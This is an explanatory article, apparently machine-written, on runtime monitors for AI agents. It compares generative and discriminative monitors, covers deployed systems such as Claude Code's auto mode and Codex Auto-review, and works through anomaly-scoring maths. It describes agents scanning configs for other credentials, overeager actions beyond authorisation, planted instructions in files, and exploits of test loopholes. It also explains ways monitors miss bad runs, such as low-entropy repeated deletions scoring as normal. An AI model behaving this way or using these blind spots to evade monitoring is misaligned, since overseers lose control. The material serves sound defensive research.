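# Generative and discriminative monitors for AI agents at runtime

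## What does a runtime monitor do, and what makes it generative or discriminative?

A runtime monitor scores an AI agent's behaviour during a run or soon after it, and can raise an alert, block an action or pass the case to a person. An AI agent here means a language model that works through a task in steps by calling tools such as a command line, file editor or web browser, reading the results and choosing the next call. Runtime monitors are now common in agent products. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions of the company's coding agent run under a monitor by default from August 14, 2026 on its plans for individuals and teams. The monitor replaces prompts that asked users to approve each command. Users had been approving 97% of those prompts.

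A generative monitor models how trajectories, the records of agent runs, are produced. It judges a run by how well different explanations, such as an honest repair or an attempted theft, fit the record. A discriminative monitor is a classifier that estimates the probability that a run is bad directly from the record, without modeling how runs are produced. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, trace the distinction to 1975, when the statistician Bradley Efron compared logistic regression, which is discriminative, with discriminant analysis, which is generative despite its name.

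### What goes in

Suppose a company tells its coding agent to repair a failing deployment, the process that installs a new version of its software on its servers. Partway through, the agent opens a file of credentials (passwords and access tokens). In a similar case at Anthropic, an agent hit an authentication error during a task and began searching configuration files for other tokens without asking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists this among the cases the company's monitor should block, since the tokens might belong to some other task.

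The monitor's raw material is the trajectory. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, write it as

T = { I, (r1, a1, o1), (r2, a2, o2), …, (rn, an, on) }

where I is the instruction and each step holds the agent's reasoning r, its action a and the observation o that comes back. In the example, I is the request to repair the deployment, one of the actions is the command that opens the file, and the observation after it is the file's contents.

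Few monitors receive all of this. One of the monitors in *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of groups of agents, receives only the current message or tool call. The monitor in *HARDE* (2026) receives the user's request, the run so far and the next proposed call. Claude Code's monitor receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic's engineers removed the agent's own prose so that it could not sway the monitor towards a bad decision, and removed tool results because a web page or file can carry hostile instructions. Restoring both made the monitor worse on their test set of overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Giving the monitor only tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The chosen input has a drawback in the credentials case, where the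 monitor would receive the command that opened the file but not the error log that might have pointed the agent there.

OpenAI chose different inputs for the monitor of its own coding agent, Codex. The reviewer in OpenAI's *Auto-review* receives messages, tool calls and tool results, and can make read-only checks to fill in missing context, but it does not see the agent's hidden reasoning. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) also leaves reasoning out, on the grounds that training can make it illegible, it does not always match the process behind the decision, and future models may reason without readable text. For its own research models, OpenAI uses nearly all the available information. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that run on the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece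 of a word) it produces. Automated investigators then examine the tool actions and any available reasoning in suspicious cases.

### From a score to an intervention

A monitor usually outputs a number. *ORBIT*'s monitor gives a score from 0 to 1, and *HARDE*'s gives one from 0 to 100 along with an allow-or-block decision. The monitors in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* use whole numbers from 1 to 10, a scale that did significantly better than a yes-or-no verdict when false alarms had to stay rare. A score lets the operator choose the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms by setting a threshold, and change it later, whereas a yes-or-no verdict fixes that trade-off inside the monitor. *ORBIT*'s default threshold is 0.5, and the system logs every score so that researchers can try other thresholds afterwards.

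Designs differ in how they respond above the threshold. *ORBIT* stops the tool call and informs the agent. Claude Code returns the denial to the agent with a reason and an instruction to find a safer path. It goes back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews. Liu and colleagues' monitor also identifies the first faulty step, so the system can roll back to the state before it and try again.

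*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent needs no approval, so the monitor did not review them. It reviewed the other 720 and approved 713. After the seven denials, the agent found a safer way to proceed four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

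Human review matters more where the stakes are higher. For OpenAI's research models, a likely breach of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the full sequence of review as of October: activation probes, then a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally people. Once someone decides to stop a job, the system in OpenAI's *Control Room* halts the model's output within 35 seconds.

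### Counting hits and false alarms

A threshold sorts cases into four groups, and most measures used to compare monitors are calculated from the number of cases in each group. The table below applies error rates that Anthropic reported for Claude Code's monitor to 10,000 imaginary actions. The monitor blocked 0.4% of ordinary tool calls and missed 17% of real overeager actions. The table assumes that 100 of the actions are bad, a number chosen only to make the arithmetic easy.

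| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Good actions | 40 | 9,860 | 9,900 |
| Total | 123 | 9,877 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all actions that are bad, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of bad actions that the monitor flags, here 83%, and the miss rate is the remaining 17%. The false-positive rate is the share of good actions that the monitor flags, here 40 of 9,900, or 0.4%. Precision is the share of flagged actions that are bad, here 83 of 123, or 67%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.74. A change in the base rate changes precision and F1 but not recall or the false-positive rate, as long as the good and bad actions stay the same in kind.

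AUROC evaluates a monitor's scores without a threshold. It is the probability that a random bad case scores higher than a random good one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the monitor returns only flag or no flag, many pairs tie, and counting each tie as half a win gives an AUROC of 0.91 for this table.

The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it rests on only 52 actions, about nine of which were missed. A sample that size is consistent with a true miss rate of roughly 9% to 30%. The trade-off between misses and false alarms is clearer. Claude Code's monitor has a fast filter, instructed to err towards blocking, and a slower second stage that reviews whatever the filter flags, using written reasoning. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. Adding the second stage cut false alarms about twentyfold but let more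 than twice as many overeager actions through.

### Two ways to reach the same probability

Write x for whatever part of the trajectory the monitor receives, and y for the label, good or bad. The operator wants P(bad|x), the probability that the run is bad given the record. Bayes' rule connects it to quantities that run in the opposite direction:

P(bad|x) = P(x|bad) × P(bad) / P(x)

Here P(x|bad) is the probability that a bad run would produce exactly this record, P(bad) is the base rate of bad runs, and P(x) is the overall probability of the record across good and bad runs. A generative monitor estimates these three terms and uses them to compute P(bad|x). A discriminative monitor estimates P(bad|x) directly, without estimating the probability of the record. Some generative monitors have only a baseline, a model of normal behaviour learned from runs that their builders assume to be good.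 These monitors estimate P(x|good) and do not model bad runs.

The same kind of neural network can do either job. Kasa and colleagues, who work on text classification, put the label in front of the text and train a language model to predict each token from the label and the tokens before it. Multiplied together, those predictions give P(x|y):

P(x|y) = P(x1|y) × P(x2|x1, y) × P(x3|x1, x2, y) × …

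To classify a new text, their generative classifier runs the model once for each possible label, with the label placed before the text, and picks the label that makes the text most probable. For an agent monitor, this would mean scoring the whole transcript twice, once labelled as a good run and once as a bad one. They also test a version of this classifier with the label at the end, which needs only one pass. They call it pseudo-generative because it does not strictly model P(x|y), the probability of the text given the label. Their discriminative classifier turns the text into a list of numbers, and a final layer converts these into a probability for each label.

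An LLM judge is a language model prompted to read a trajectory and give a verdict. It runs on "generative AI", the term for systems that produce text, images and the like, but it is a discriminative monitor because it takes the transcript as input and outputs a verdict. The judge's prompt in *PreAct-Bench* (2026) describes the suspicion score as the probability that the trajectory contains something unethical, which is P(bad|x). Liu and colleagues call their monitor a "generative verifier", but it is also discriminative in the sense used here, because they train it to produce the right verdict and error step given the trajectory, and never to predict the trajectory itself. Every other monitor described above is discriminative too, including OpenAI's activation classifiers.

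### The likelihood ratio

Suppose for a moment that both P(x|bad) and P(x|good) are known exactly. Their quotient is the likelihood ratio,

L(x) = P(x|bad) / P(x|good)

and it measures how much more probable the record is if the run is bad than if it is good. In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that no detection rule can beat a threshold on this ratio. Fix the false-positive rate at some level, flag the trajectories with the highest ratios until that level is reached, and recall is as high as any rule could make it.

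Flagging a trajectory x adds P(x|good) to the false-positive rate and P(x|bad) to recall, so L(x) is the recall gained per unit of false-positive rate. The best policy therefore flags trajectories in descending order of L(x) until it reaches the permitted false-positive rate. Any other policy flags some trajectories with a lower ratio while passing over some with a higher one, and flagging the latter instead would raise recall at the same false-positive rate.

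A discriminative monitor never computes this ratio, but a perfect one contains it. Write Bayes' rule once for bad and once for good, and divide the first by the second. P(x) cancels, and taking logarithms leaves

log( P(bad|x) / P(good|x) ) = log L(x) + log( P(bad) / P(good) )

The left side is the classifier's log-odds. The last term on the right is the log of the prior odds, which depends on the base rate and is the same for every trajectory. A perfect classifier therefore ranks trajectories in the same order as the likelihood ratio and achieves the same recall at every false-positive rate.

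The constant still matters to anyone who reads the score as a probability. Liu and colleagues trained and tested their monitor on 63,484 trajectories, half of them anomalous. The prior odds are therefore even, so the last term is zero and a well-calibrated output of 90% means a likelihood ratio of 9. At the table's 1% base rate, the prior odds are 1 to 99, so the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%.

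### Where the two approaches part

With unlimited data and a correct model, generative and discriminative monitors would give the same verdicts. In practice, data is limited and models are imperfect, so the two kinds of monitor make errors on different cases.

A trajectory can run to many thousands of tokens, most of them irrelevant to whether the agent is behaving well. A generative monitor has to assign a probability to all of them, including the contents of log files, and a small error repeated over a long log can outweigh the few tokens that matter. A discriminative monitor can learn to ignore the log, but it needs labelled examples of both good and bad behaviour, and the bad ones are scarce. Anthropic's set of real overeager actions held 52, compared with 10,000 calls from ordinary traffic. A generative monitor that models only good runs can learn from the ordinary traffic alone, provided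 that nearly all of it is good.

Both kinds of monitor have trouble with bad behaviour that nobody has collected examples of. P(x|bad) is an average over every kind of bad run, weighted by how common each kind is, and nobody knows the full list or the weights. A classifier trained on deletions and data theft has no examples of an agent searching for passwords, so its score for one is an extrapolation. A generative monitor that learned P(x|bad) from the same examples has the same gap, but it also has the other half of the ratio, P(x|good), which can still show that the run is unlike normal work. LLM judges fit this description less well, because much of their knowledge comes from general training and written criteria rather than labelled trajectories. Claude Code's monitor, for example, came with more than twenty default rules on what to block.

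How much these differences matter in practice has to be measured, and most of the direct comparisons come from outside agent monitoring. Kasa and colleagues, for instance, used nine datasets of texts like film reviews and news articles.

### What each monitor would need to know about the credentials file

Existing monitors treat the example differently. *HARDE*'s monitor prompt counts harmful use of information as suspicious, but not access alone. OpenAI designed Auto-review to block probing for credentials, but it reviews only actions that need approval to cross the sandbox boundary. In Claude Code, as Anthropic first described it, the monitor doesn't check the built-in file-reading tool because reading changes nothing, but it may check a shell command that opens the same file.

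A discriminative monitor estimates what share of runs that look like this one turn out to be bad. To estimate this share from data, its builders need correctly labeled past runs in which an agent opened a credentials file, some honest and some not. The monitor's input must also contain whatever separates the two groups. If the difference is in the error log and the monitor never receives the log, more examples will not help.

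A generative monitor estimates how often an agent that is honestly repairing this deployment would open this file at this point, and how often an agent would do so if it were overstepping its task or following instructions that someone had planted in a file. Both estimates depend on what happened earlier in the run, such as the error that the deployment produced and whether the repair requires a login. The monitor also needs a prior, which is how likely each of those situations was before the agent opened the file.

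## How does a model of normal behaviour score an agent, and is improbable behaviour bad behaviour?

A monitor that has only a model of normal behaviour raises an alarm when a run x has a low probability under that model, written P(x|good). The alarm is useful only if improbable behaviour is usually bad. Most research testing this assumption uses images or security logs, and only a few systems monitor agents this way.

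### Scoring a run step by step

The builders first collect runs that they assume to be good, then fit a model that predicts each step from the steps before it. The simplest choice is a Markov chain, in which the next action depends only on the current one, so fitting it means counting. Suppose that in past deployment repairs the agent went from reading the error log to editing a configuration file 60% of the time, from the edit to running the tests 70% of the time, and from the tests to deploying 80% of the time. Once the agent has read the log, the probability of the whole path is

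0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336

Over a long run this product becomes too small to work with, so monitors add up the negative logarithms of the probabilities instead. Each negative logarithm is the surprisal of its event, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. An event that is certain has a surprisal of zero. The three transitions have surprisals of 0.51, 0.36 and 0.22 nats, an average of about 0.36 per step.

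Now suppose the agent opens the credentials file after the edit instead of running the tests, a transition that no past run contains. Raw counts would give it a probability of zero and an infinite surprisal. Builders avoid this by adding a small number to every count. If the agent has 20 possible actions and the builders saw 1,000 edits, adding one to each count gives the new transition a probability of 1/1,020, or about 0.001, and a surprisal of 6.9 nats. If deployment still follows with probability 0.8, the run's average rises to about 2.5 nats per step. The surprisal of the unseen transition depends partly on how much data the builders had. With 100,000 observed edits, it would be 11.5 nats.

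Run length matters too. If the same odd step occurs in an otherwise ordinary 30-step run, the average surprisal rises only from 0.36 to about 0.58 nats, so a threshold of 1 nat would catch the short run and miss the long one. Adding up the surprisals has the opposite fault, because an ordinary 30-step run totals 10.9 nats, more than the 7.6 of the three-step run with the credentials file. Taking the largest single surprisal gives 6.9 nats for both odd runs, but a longer run has more chances to contain a rare, harmless step. *Good Enough to Learn* (2025), which looks for faults in vehicle logs, scores tokens one at a time. It flags a token if its surprisal is above a threshold, or if it is not among the model's k most likely tokens at that position.

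A language model can replace the table of counts. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026), a study of attack detection in computer logs, multiplies next-token probabilities as Kasa and colleagues' text classifier does, but conditions them on earlier logs instead of a label. It then averages the surprisal over the tokens and takes the exponential to get the perplexity. In the Markov example, the ordinary path has a perplexity of 1.4, and the path through the credentials file has a perplexity of 12.8. The method classifies any entry with a perplexity above a threshold as an attack, assuming that attacks produce logs whose vocabulary, syntax and order differ from those of normal logs.

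The choice of tokens to include in the average can greatly affect how well a monitor detects misuse. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, fine-tuned a language model on simulated logs of office workers with no recorded misuse, then used average surprisal to find the days on which other workers misused their access. Each day's text included profile fields, such as the worker's place in the organisation and a simulated personality, and a list of activities. With every token in the average, the AUROC was 0.663. Counting only the activity tokens raised it to 0.843, with the same model and predictions. The profile tokens alone gave 0.464, slightly worse than guessing.

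An agent's trajectory is a similar mixture, because the agent produces the calls and the environment produces the tool results. A baseline can use a web page as context for scoring the next action without adding the page's surprisal to the agent's score.

### Two baselines for agents

In 1987, Dorothy Denning proposed detecting intruders by comparing a computer's audit records with statistical profiles of each user's normal activity. In 1996, Stephanie Forrest and colleagues applied the idea to programs. They recorded short sequences of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, and treated unfamiliar sequences as signs of an intrusion. Much of this work now uses language models. *Next-generation cyberattack detection with large language models* (2026) lists several fine-tuned models, including LogBERT and LAnoBERT, with F1 scores above 0.95 on benchmark logs.

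*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) builds a baseline of normal agent behaviour from rules. It reads the tool calls that pass through a gateway between the agent and its tools, and doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning. One of its test agents directs clinic patients by extracting their symptoms, looking up the right departments and fetching a checklist from each. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress may go to orthopaedics before psychiatry or after it, so a simple list of permitted sequences would need to include every possible order.

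TraceAegis avoids this by sorting the tools into levels. A tool can directly trigger only tools on the next level down, and tools on the same level can run in any order. The system then cuts each past run into short units, so the patient's run becomes one unit that ends in orthopaedics and another that ends in psychiatry. A language model summarises units of the same shape into a rule with conditions, for example that knee pain or arm pain leads to an orthopaedic referral. TraceAegis checks whether each unit of a new run has occurred before and, if so, whether it meets the rule's conditions. The first check is in effect a very coarse probability model, which gives every unfamiliar unit a probability of zero and treats all familiar ones alike.

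The benchmark for TraceAegis has 1,300 good and 300 abnormal traces for each of two agents, the clinic agent and one that files purchase requests. Half of the abnormal traces follow a new sequence of calls. The others follow a familiar sequence with the wrong contents, such as sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department. With DeepSeek-V3 as the underlying language model, TraceAegis reached an F1 of 0.965 for the clinic agent and 0.932 for the purchasing agent. DeepSeek-V3 judging the traces on its own reached 0.850 and 0.842. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, TraceAegis scored 0.814 and 0.739. Removing the levels lowered the clinic score with DeepSeek-V3 the most, to 0.756, because the rules then merged the procedures of several departments. Removing the conditions lowered it to 0.908.

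Liu, Ruan and colleagues also tested the system during an exercise in which a technology company's staff attacked one of the company's own agents. It flagged 132 of the 140 runs in which the attackers had disturbed the agent's usual path. In one attack, hidden text in a configuration file made the agent write its report before the verification step that should have come first.

By design, new data can add relations between tools but never remove them, so if the training runs accidentally include an attack, its path stays permitted. The benchmark also has no category for legitimate runs that take a new path, which are the most likely to cause false alarms.

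*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) uses a neural network instead of rules. Advani first turned each step of a run into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the step's meaning, and averaged the embeddings. Standard anomaly detectors applied to these averages reached an F1 of at most 0.69, because averaging diluted the odd steps, much as in the 30-step example.

The final design is a recurrent autoencoder. One network reads the steps in order and compresses them into 128 numbers, and another tries to rebuild the sequence from those numbers. After training on good runs only, the pair should rebuild familiar sequences well and strange ones badly, so the rebuilding error can serve as an anomaly score. A third network compresses the task description. Contrastive training moves each task's numbers closer to those of its own trajectory and away from those of other trajectories in the same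 batch. The training objective adds the two parts:

loss = contrastive loss + 0.5 × reconstruction loss

This makes Trajectory Guard a hybrid. Reconstruction error measures departure from normal runs, but it is not a probability, because it need not sum to 1 over all possible trajectories. The contrastive part learns to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones, which is a discriminative task. Advani also chose the alarm threshold using synthetic anomalies, so the monitor did not learn from good runs alone.

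Advani trained the network on 5,752 good trajectories from two public collections. To test it, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three out-of-place steps into trajectories the network had never seen. F1 was 0.88 on the first collection, of customer requests in fields such as banking and telecoms, and 0.94 on the second, of structured tool calls. On validation data, training with both parts of the objective gave an F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.82 for contrastive training alone and 0.75 for reconstruction alone. Trajectory Guard took 32 milliseconds per trajectory, while the language models that Advani used as judges took 557 to 892. The best judge, Gemini Flash 1.5, had an F1 of 0.95 on the two collections combined, slightly above Trajectory Guard's 0.92.

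F1 fell from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of eleven or more. Advani's explanation is that 128 numbers can't hold a long sequence, so the network rebuilds even good long runs badly. More numbers might help, but Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) warn in a review for physicists in *Machine Learning* that a sufficiently flexible autoencoder learns to copy any input, including abnormal ones. Its error then no longer separates abnormal inputs from normal ones.

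These tests leave the false-alarm rate in real use uncertain. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of agent monitors. Anomalies made up about half of TraceAegis's test set and 45.5% of Trajectory Guard's synthetic one. Trajectory Guard's recall of 0.86 and 0.92 on two outside collections of failed and attacked runs is even harder to interpret, because neither collection contains a good run, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 1.

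The synthetic anomalies were often harmless. In one, an agent handling a phone contract also searched for new applications to download. In another, an agent closed the music app halfway through a request for music charts. The scores show that Trajectory Guard can find steps that do not belong, but not whether it can find harmful ones.

### Improbable compared with what?

Suppose that, after an edit, the agent opens the credentials file in one good run out of a thousand, and opens the release notes of an obscure software library just as often. Both actions have a surprisal of 6.9 nats, so a baseline used alone scores them the same. Suppose also that 30% of agents that are overstepping their task open the credentials file after an edit, but only 0.1% open the release notes. The likelihood ratio is then 300 for the credentials file and 1 for the release notes. If 1% of runs are bad, opening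 the credentials file raises the probability that a run is bad to about 75%, while opening the release notes leaves it at 1%.

A monitor with only a baseline still compares two hypotheses, but the second is unstated. Let an agent have V possible actions, and imagine an alternative agent that picks among them at random. It produces any particular run of T steps with probability (1/V)^T. The log of the likelihood ratio between this random agent and the baseline, divided by the number of steps, is

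(1/T) × log( (1/V)^T / P(x|good) ) = average surprisal − log V

Since log V is a constant, ranking runs by average surprisal is the same as ranking them by how well a random agent explains them per step, relative to the model of normal behaviour. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, note that the machine-learning researcher Christopher Bishop interpreted density scores the same way, as a ratio against a uniform alternative.

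Random choice is a poor model of misbehaviour, because an agent that steals credentials mostly does ordinary work around the theft. In the Markov example, with 20 possible actions, even the path through the credentials file is about four times as probable under the baseline as under random choice.

A high score can also have causes unrelated to intent. Angdembay lists three: the day may be unusual for that worker, the worker may differ from the people in the training data, or the record may contain fields that are hard to predict. The second cause appeared in the simulated office logs, where the fine-tuned model's surprisal at the same activities rose when Angdembay replaced one worker's profile with another's.

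A baseline can also give bad behaviour a low anomaly score. If agents in the supposedly good runs used to build it sometimes borrowed credentials to finish a task, it will count borrowing credentials as normal.

### When foreign data look more normal than the training data

A model that has learned one kind of data well can still assign higher probability to another kind that it has never seen. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found this in image models in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*. They trained Glow, a model that computes the exact probability density of an image, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then scored new CIFAR-10 photographs and pictures of house numbers from a collection called SVHN, using a measure in which fewer bits mean higher probability density. The photographs scored 3.46 bits per dimension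 and the house numbers 2.39. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value, so the house numbers scored about 3,300 bits lower over a whole image.

Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same pattern beyond Glow, in a variational autoencoder and in PixelCNN, which predicts an image one value at a time, much as a language model predicts tokens. The effect went in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the photographs.

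Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the asymmetry with a standard identity. If data come from a source Q and the baseline is P, then

average surprisal of Q's data under P = KL(Q‖P) + H(Q)

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from P, which is what a monitor should measure. The second, the entropy of Q, measures how unpredictable Q's data are in themselves. House numbers are simpler than photographs, so their entropy is probably much lower, and this reduction can outweigh the divergence.

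Suppose that honest agents choose each step at random, making an edit with probability 0.9 and running the tests with probability 0.1. A baseline that matches these probabilities exactly gives an edit a surprisal of 0.105 nats and a test run 2.303, so honest work averages 0.325 nats per step. An agent that only makes edits has zero entropy and a divergence of 0.105 nats from the baseline, so its average surprisal is 0.105. The baseline therefore rates the agent that never runs the tests as more normal than the honest ones.

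Over 100 steps, a run with no tests is the single most probable sequence. It is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with ten tests. But about 17 trillion sequences have ten tests, and together they account for 13% of honest runs, while only about one honest run in 38,000 has no tests. In information theory, the typical set is the set of sequences whose average surprisal is close to the entropy. It contains nearly all long honest runs but excludes the most probable one.

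The same thing happens with continuous data in many dimensions. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) gives the example of a bell-shaped distribution in 784 dimensions. Its density is highest at the centre, yet almost all of its samples lie about 28 units away.

A natural remedy is a two-sided test, which flags runs that are either too probable or too improbable. It would catch the agent that never runs the tests. But it would miss an agent that runs them exactly every tenth step, because that run's average surprisal is exactly normal, even though such a regular pattern would almost never arise by chance.

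Researchers disagree about how much of the failure comes from the data and how much from badly fitted models. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that their explanation may be incomplete. If photographs and house numbers never overlap, a perfect model of photographs would give house numbers a density of zero, however low their entropy.

### Why the choice of units matters

Le Lan and Dinh describe another problem, which affects even a perfect model: its ranking of behaviours can change with the way the data are written down. Suppose a monitor tracks how long each command takes, and the durations t in good runs follow the density e^(−t), with t in seconds. A command that takes 0.01 seconds has a density of 0.99, and one that takes a second has a density of 0.37, so the quick command looks more normal. If the monitor records the logarithm of the duration instead, the rule for changing variables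 multiplies the density by t, giving 0.0099 for the quick command and 0.37 for the slow one. The slow command now looks more normal, although the commands and the information recorded about them are the same.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for any continuous density that is positive everywhere, a reversible change of coordinates can give each point any desired density, under mild conditions. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can also swap the densities of a normal and an abnormal point while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Whether a point counts as "normal" therefore depends on how the data are represented, and the density gives no basis for choosing one representation over another.

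The strict form of this argument does not apply to token probabilities, because a sequence of tokens has a probability rather than a density, and relabelling the tokens does not change it. But the probability still depends on how the builders divide behaviour into events. Opening the credentials file may have a probability of 0.4 if the log records only that the agent ran a shell command, but 0.001 if it also records the file's name. Le Lan and Dinh make the same point about tokenisation, the way a language system cuts text into pieces.

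The entropy problem applies fully to tokens, because Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's identity also holds for discrete data. Language models predict repeated text easily, so if an agent deletes one file after another with nearly identical commands, its average surprisal could fall as the damage grows. Typical sets also apply to tokens, as the coin example shows.

Baselines over embeddings have all of these problems, including the dependence on coordinates. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) illustrate this dependence in *Trust The Typical*, using ordinary text rather than agent runs. They measured how far 10,000 safe texts and 2,000 toxic ones lay from the average safe text. On the same texts and embeddings, plain distance gave an AUROC of 0.733, while a distance that adjusts for how the safe texts spread out in each direction gave 0.944.

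Their full system, T3, describes each text's position relative to its neighbours in three embedding models, then fits a baseline to the descriptions of safe texts only. At a threshold that caught 95% of the offensive posts in one benchmark, it wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe texts, compared with 75.2% for the best competing method. However, the safe texts came from collections of instructions for chatbots and the harmful ones from separate benchmarks, so some of the success may come from telling the collections apart. T3 also reduced false refusals by 75% on OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless requests that safety filters tend to reject, which is better evidence that it does more than distinguish between collections.

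### Dividing by a background model

The main repair is to replace the flat alternative with a second model of ordinary data, called a background model, and score each run by

log P(x|background) − log P(x|good)

A high score now means that the run is much less probable as normal work than it is in general. Suppose a log contains a random identifier of 32 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. No model can predict it, so its negative log-probability under the baseline is about 89 nats, far more than the 6.9 nats for opening the credentials file. The value is about the same under the background model, so the two cancel. In Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's identity, the entropy term appears in both averages and drops out. Reversible changes of coordinates also leave the ratio unchanged, because they multiply both densities by the same correction factor, which is t in the example of command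 durations.

For images, researchers have built background models from randomly altered training images, from large collections of unrelated pictures and from file compressors. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) compared a compressor-based ratio with the one-sided and two-sided tests, using models that predict images value by value. The table gives the AUROC for each pair of collections. CelebA contains photographs of faces, and TinyImageNet photographs of many kinds of object.

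| Trained on | Foreign images | Flag low likelihood | Flag low or high likelihood | Ratio to background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | House numbers | 0.15 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| TinyImageNet | House numbers | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.56 |

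The ratio does very well for the model trained on faces but badly for the one trained on TinyImageNet, doing worse than random guessing on one of that model's two pairs. According to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's analysis, the ratio works when the foreign data are no further from the background model than the normal data are. Nothing guarantees that this condition holds when the foreign data are unknown.

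Wang and colleagues had more consistent results with a test that does not use the likelihood. The test checks for patterns in the errors that remain after the model has predicted each value, and it scored 0.85 on the pair where the ratio scored 0.39. Choi and colleagues instead trained five models and penalised images to which the models gave different likelihoods. This method identified house numbers as foreign, although by their own analysis it should not solve the problem of typical sets.

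For text and logs, an obvious pair is a language model before and after fine-tuning on good runs, with the original model as the background. Ganguly and colleagues object that running two models takes a lot of compute and that the method assumes the original model covers every kind of anomaly. Other work corrects the surprisal with a single model. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) tries to distinguish text that a language model predicts well because it was in the training data from text that is simply predictable. The method adjusts the loss for the model's predictive entropy, which measures how uncertain its predictions were, and this separates the two groups more clearly. An agent monitor could make the same adjustment, so that a surprisal of 3 nats would add little to the score where many actions were plausible and more where one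 was nearly certain. However, the published test concerns detecting training data, not misbehaviour.

Direct tests of a background ratio on agent trajectories are hard to find. The closest work is *Hodoscope* (2026), a tool that compares groups of agent runs. It summarises each action, turns the summary into an embedding, places the embeddings on a two-dimensional map and highlights regions where one group has more actions than the other. A heavily trained model may exploit loopholes in its tests that a weaker model without that training would not. Comparing the two filters out the routine actions they share and leaves the exploits for a person to inspect. It would also filter out any misbehaviour common to both groups.

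Le Lan and Dinh point out that choosing a background still means guessing what bad behaviour looks like. For the credentials file, a general language model is a weak guess, because it reflects how often such commands appear in all kinds of text, not how often an agent overstepping its task would use them. The baseline is also crude if it ignores the user's goal and the earlier steps of the run.

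## How can a monitor explain an unusual action away?

An agent has an ordinary reason to open the credentials file if its login token has expired, but not if the token still works. A baseline that ignores the token gives both cases the same score. To separate them, a monitor needs a model of what causes the action that includes innocent causes as well as guilty ones.

Finding one cause of an event makes its other causes less likely, an effect known as explaining away. *Probabilistic Reasoning*, a chapter of a standard AI textbook, gives an example that it credits to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In it, a burglar alarm also responds to minor earthquakes, so both a burglary and an earthquake become more likely when the alarm sounds. Learning that an earthquake occurred then makes a burglary less likely, although neither event influences the other.

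In his 1988 book, Pearl represents such cases as Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, plus a table that gives the probability of each effect for every combination of its causes. Most tests of monitors built this way use mazes and planning puzzles, and very few use AI agents.

### The credentials file in numbers

Suppose one deployment repair in a thousand involves misuse, meaning that the agent seeks the passwords for some purpose other than the repair. Independently, the login token has expired in 5% of repairs. The agent opens the file with probability 0.001 if there is neither misuse nor an expired token, 0.5 if there is exactly one of them, and 0.75 if there are both.

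| Misuse | Token expired | Share of runs | Chance of opening the file | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.94905 | 0.001 | 0.000949 |
| No | Yes | 0.04995 | 0.5 | 0.024975 |
| Yes | No | 0.00095 | 0.5 | 0.000475 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.00005 | 0.75 | 0.0000375 |

The products add up to 0.02644, so the agent opens the file in about 2.6% of runs. The two rows with misuse contribute 0.00051 of that, and dividing gives

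P(misuse | file opened) = 0.0005125 / 0.02644 ≈ 1.9%

The monitor now checks whether the token was working. If it had expired, only the second and fourth rows remain, and the probability of misuse falls to 0.0000375 / 0.0250125, or about 0.15%. If it was working, the first and third rows remain, and the probability rises to 0.000475 / 0.001424, or about 33%.

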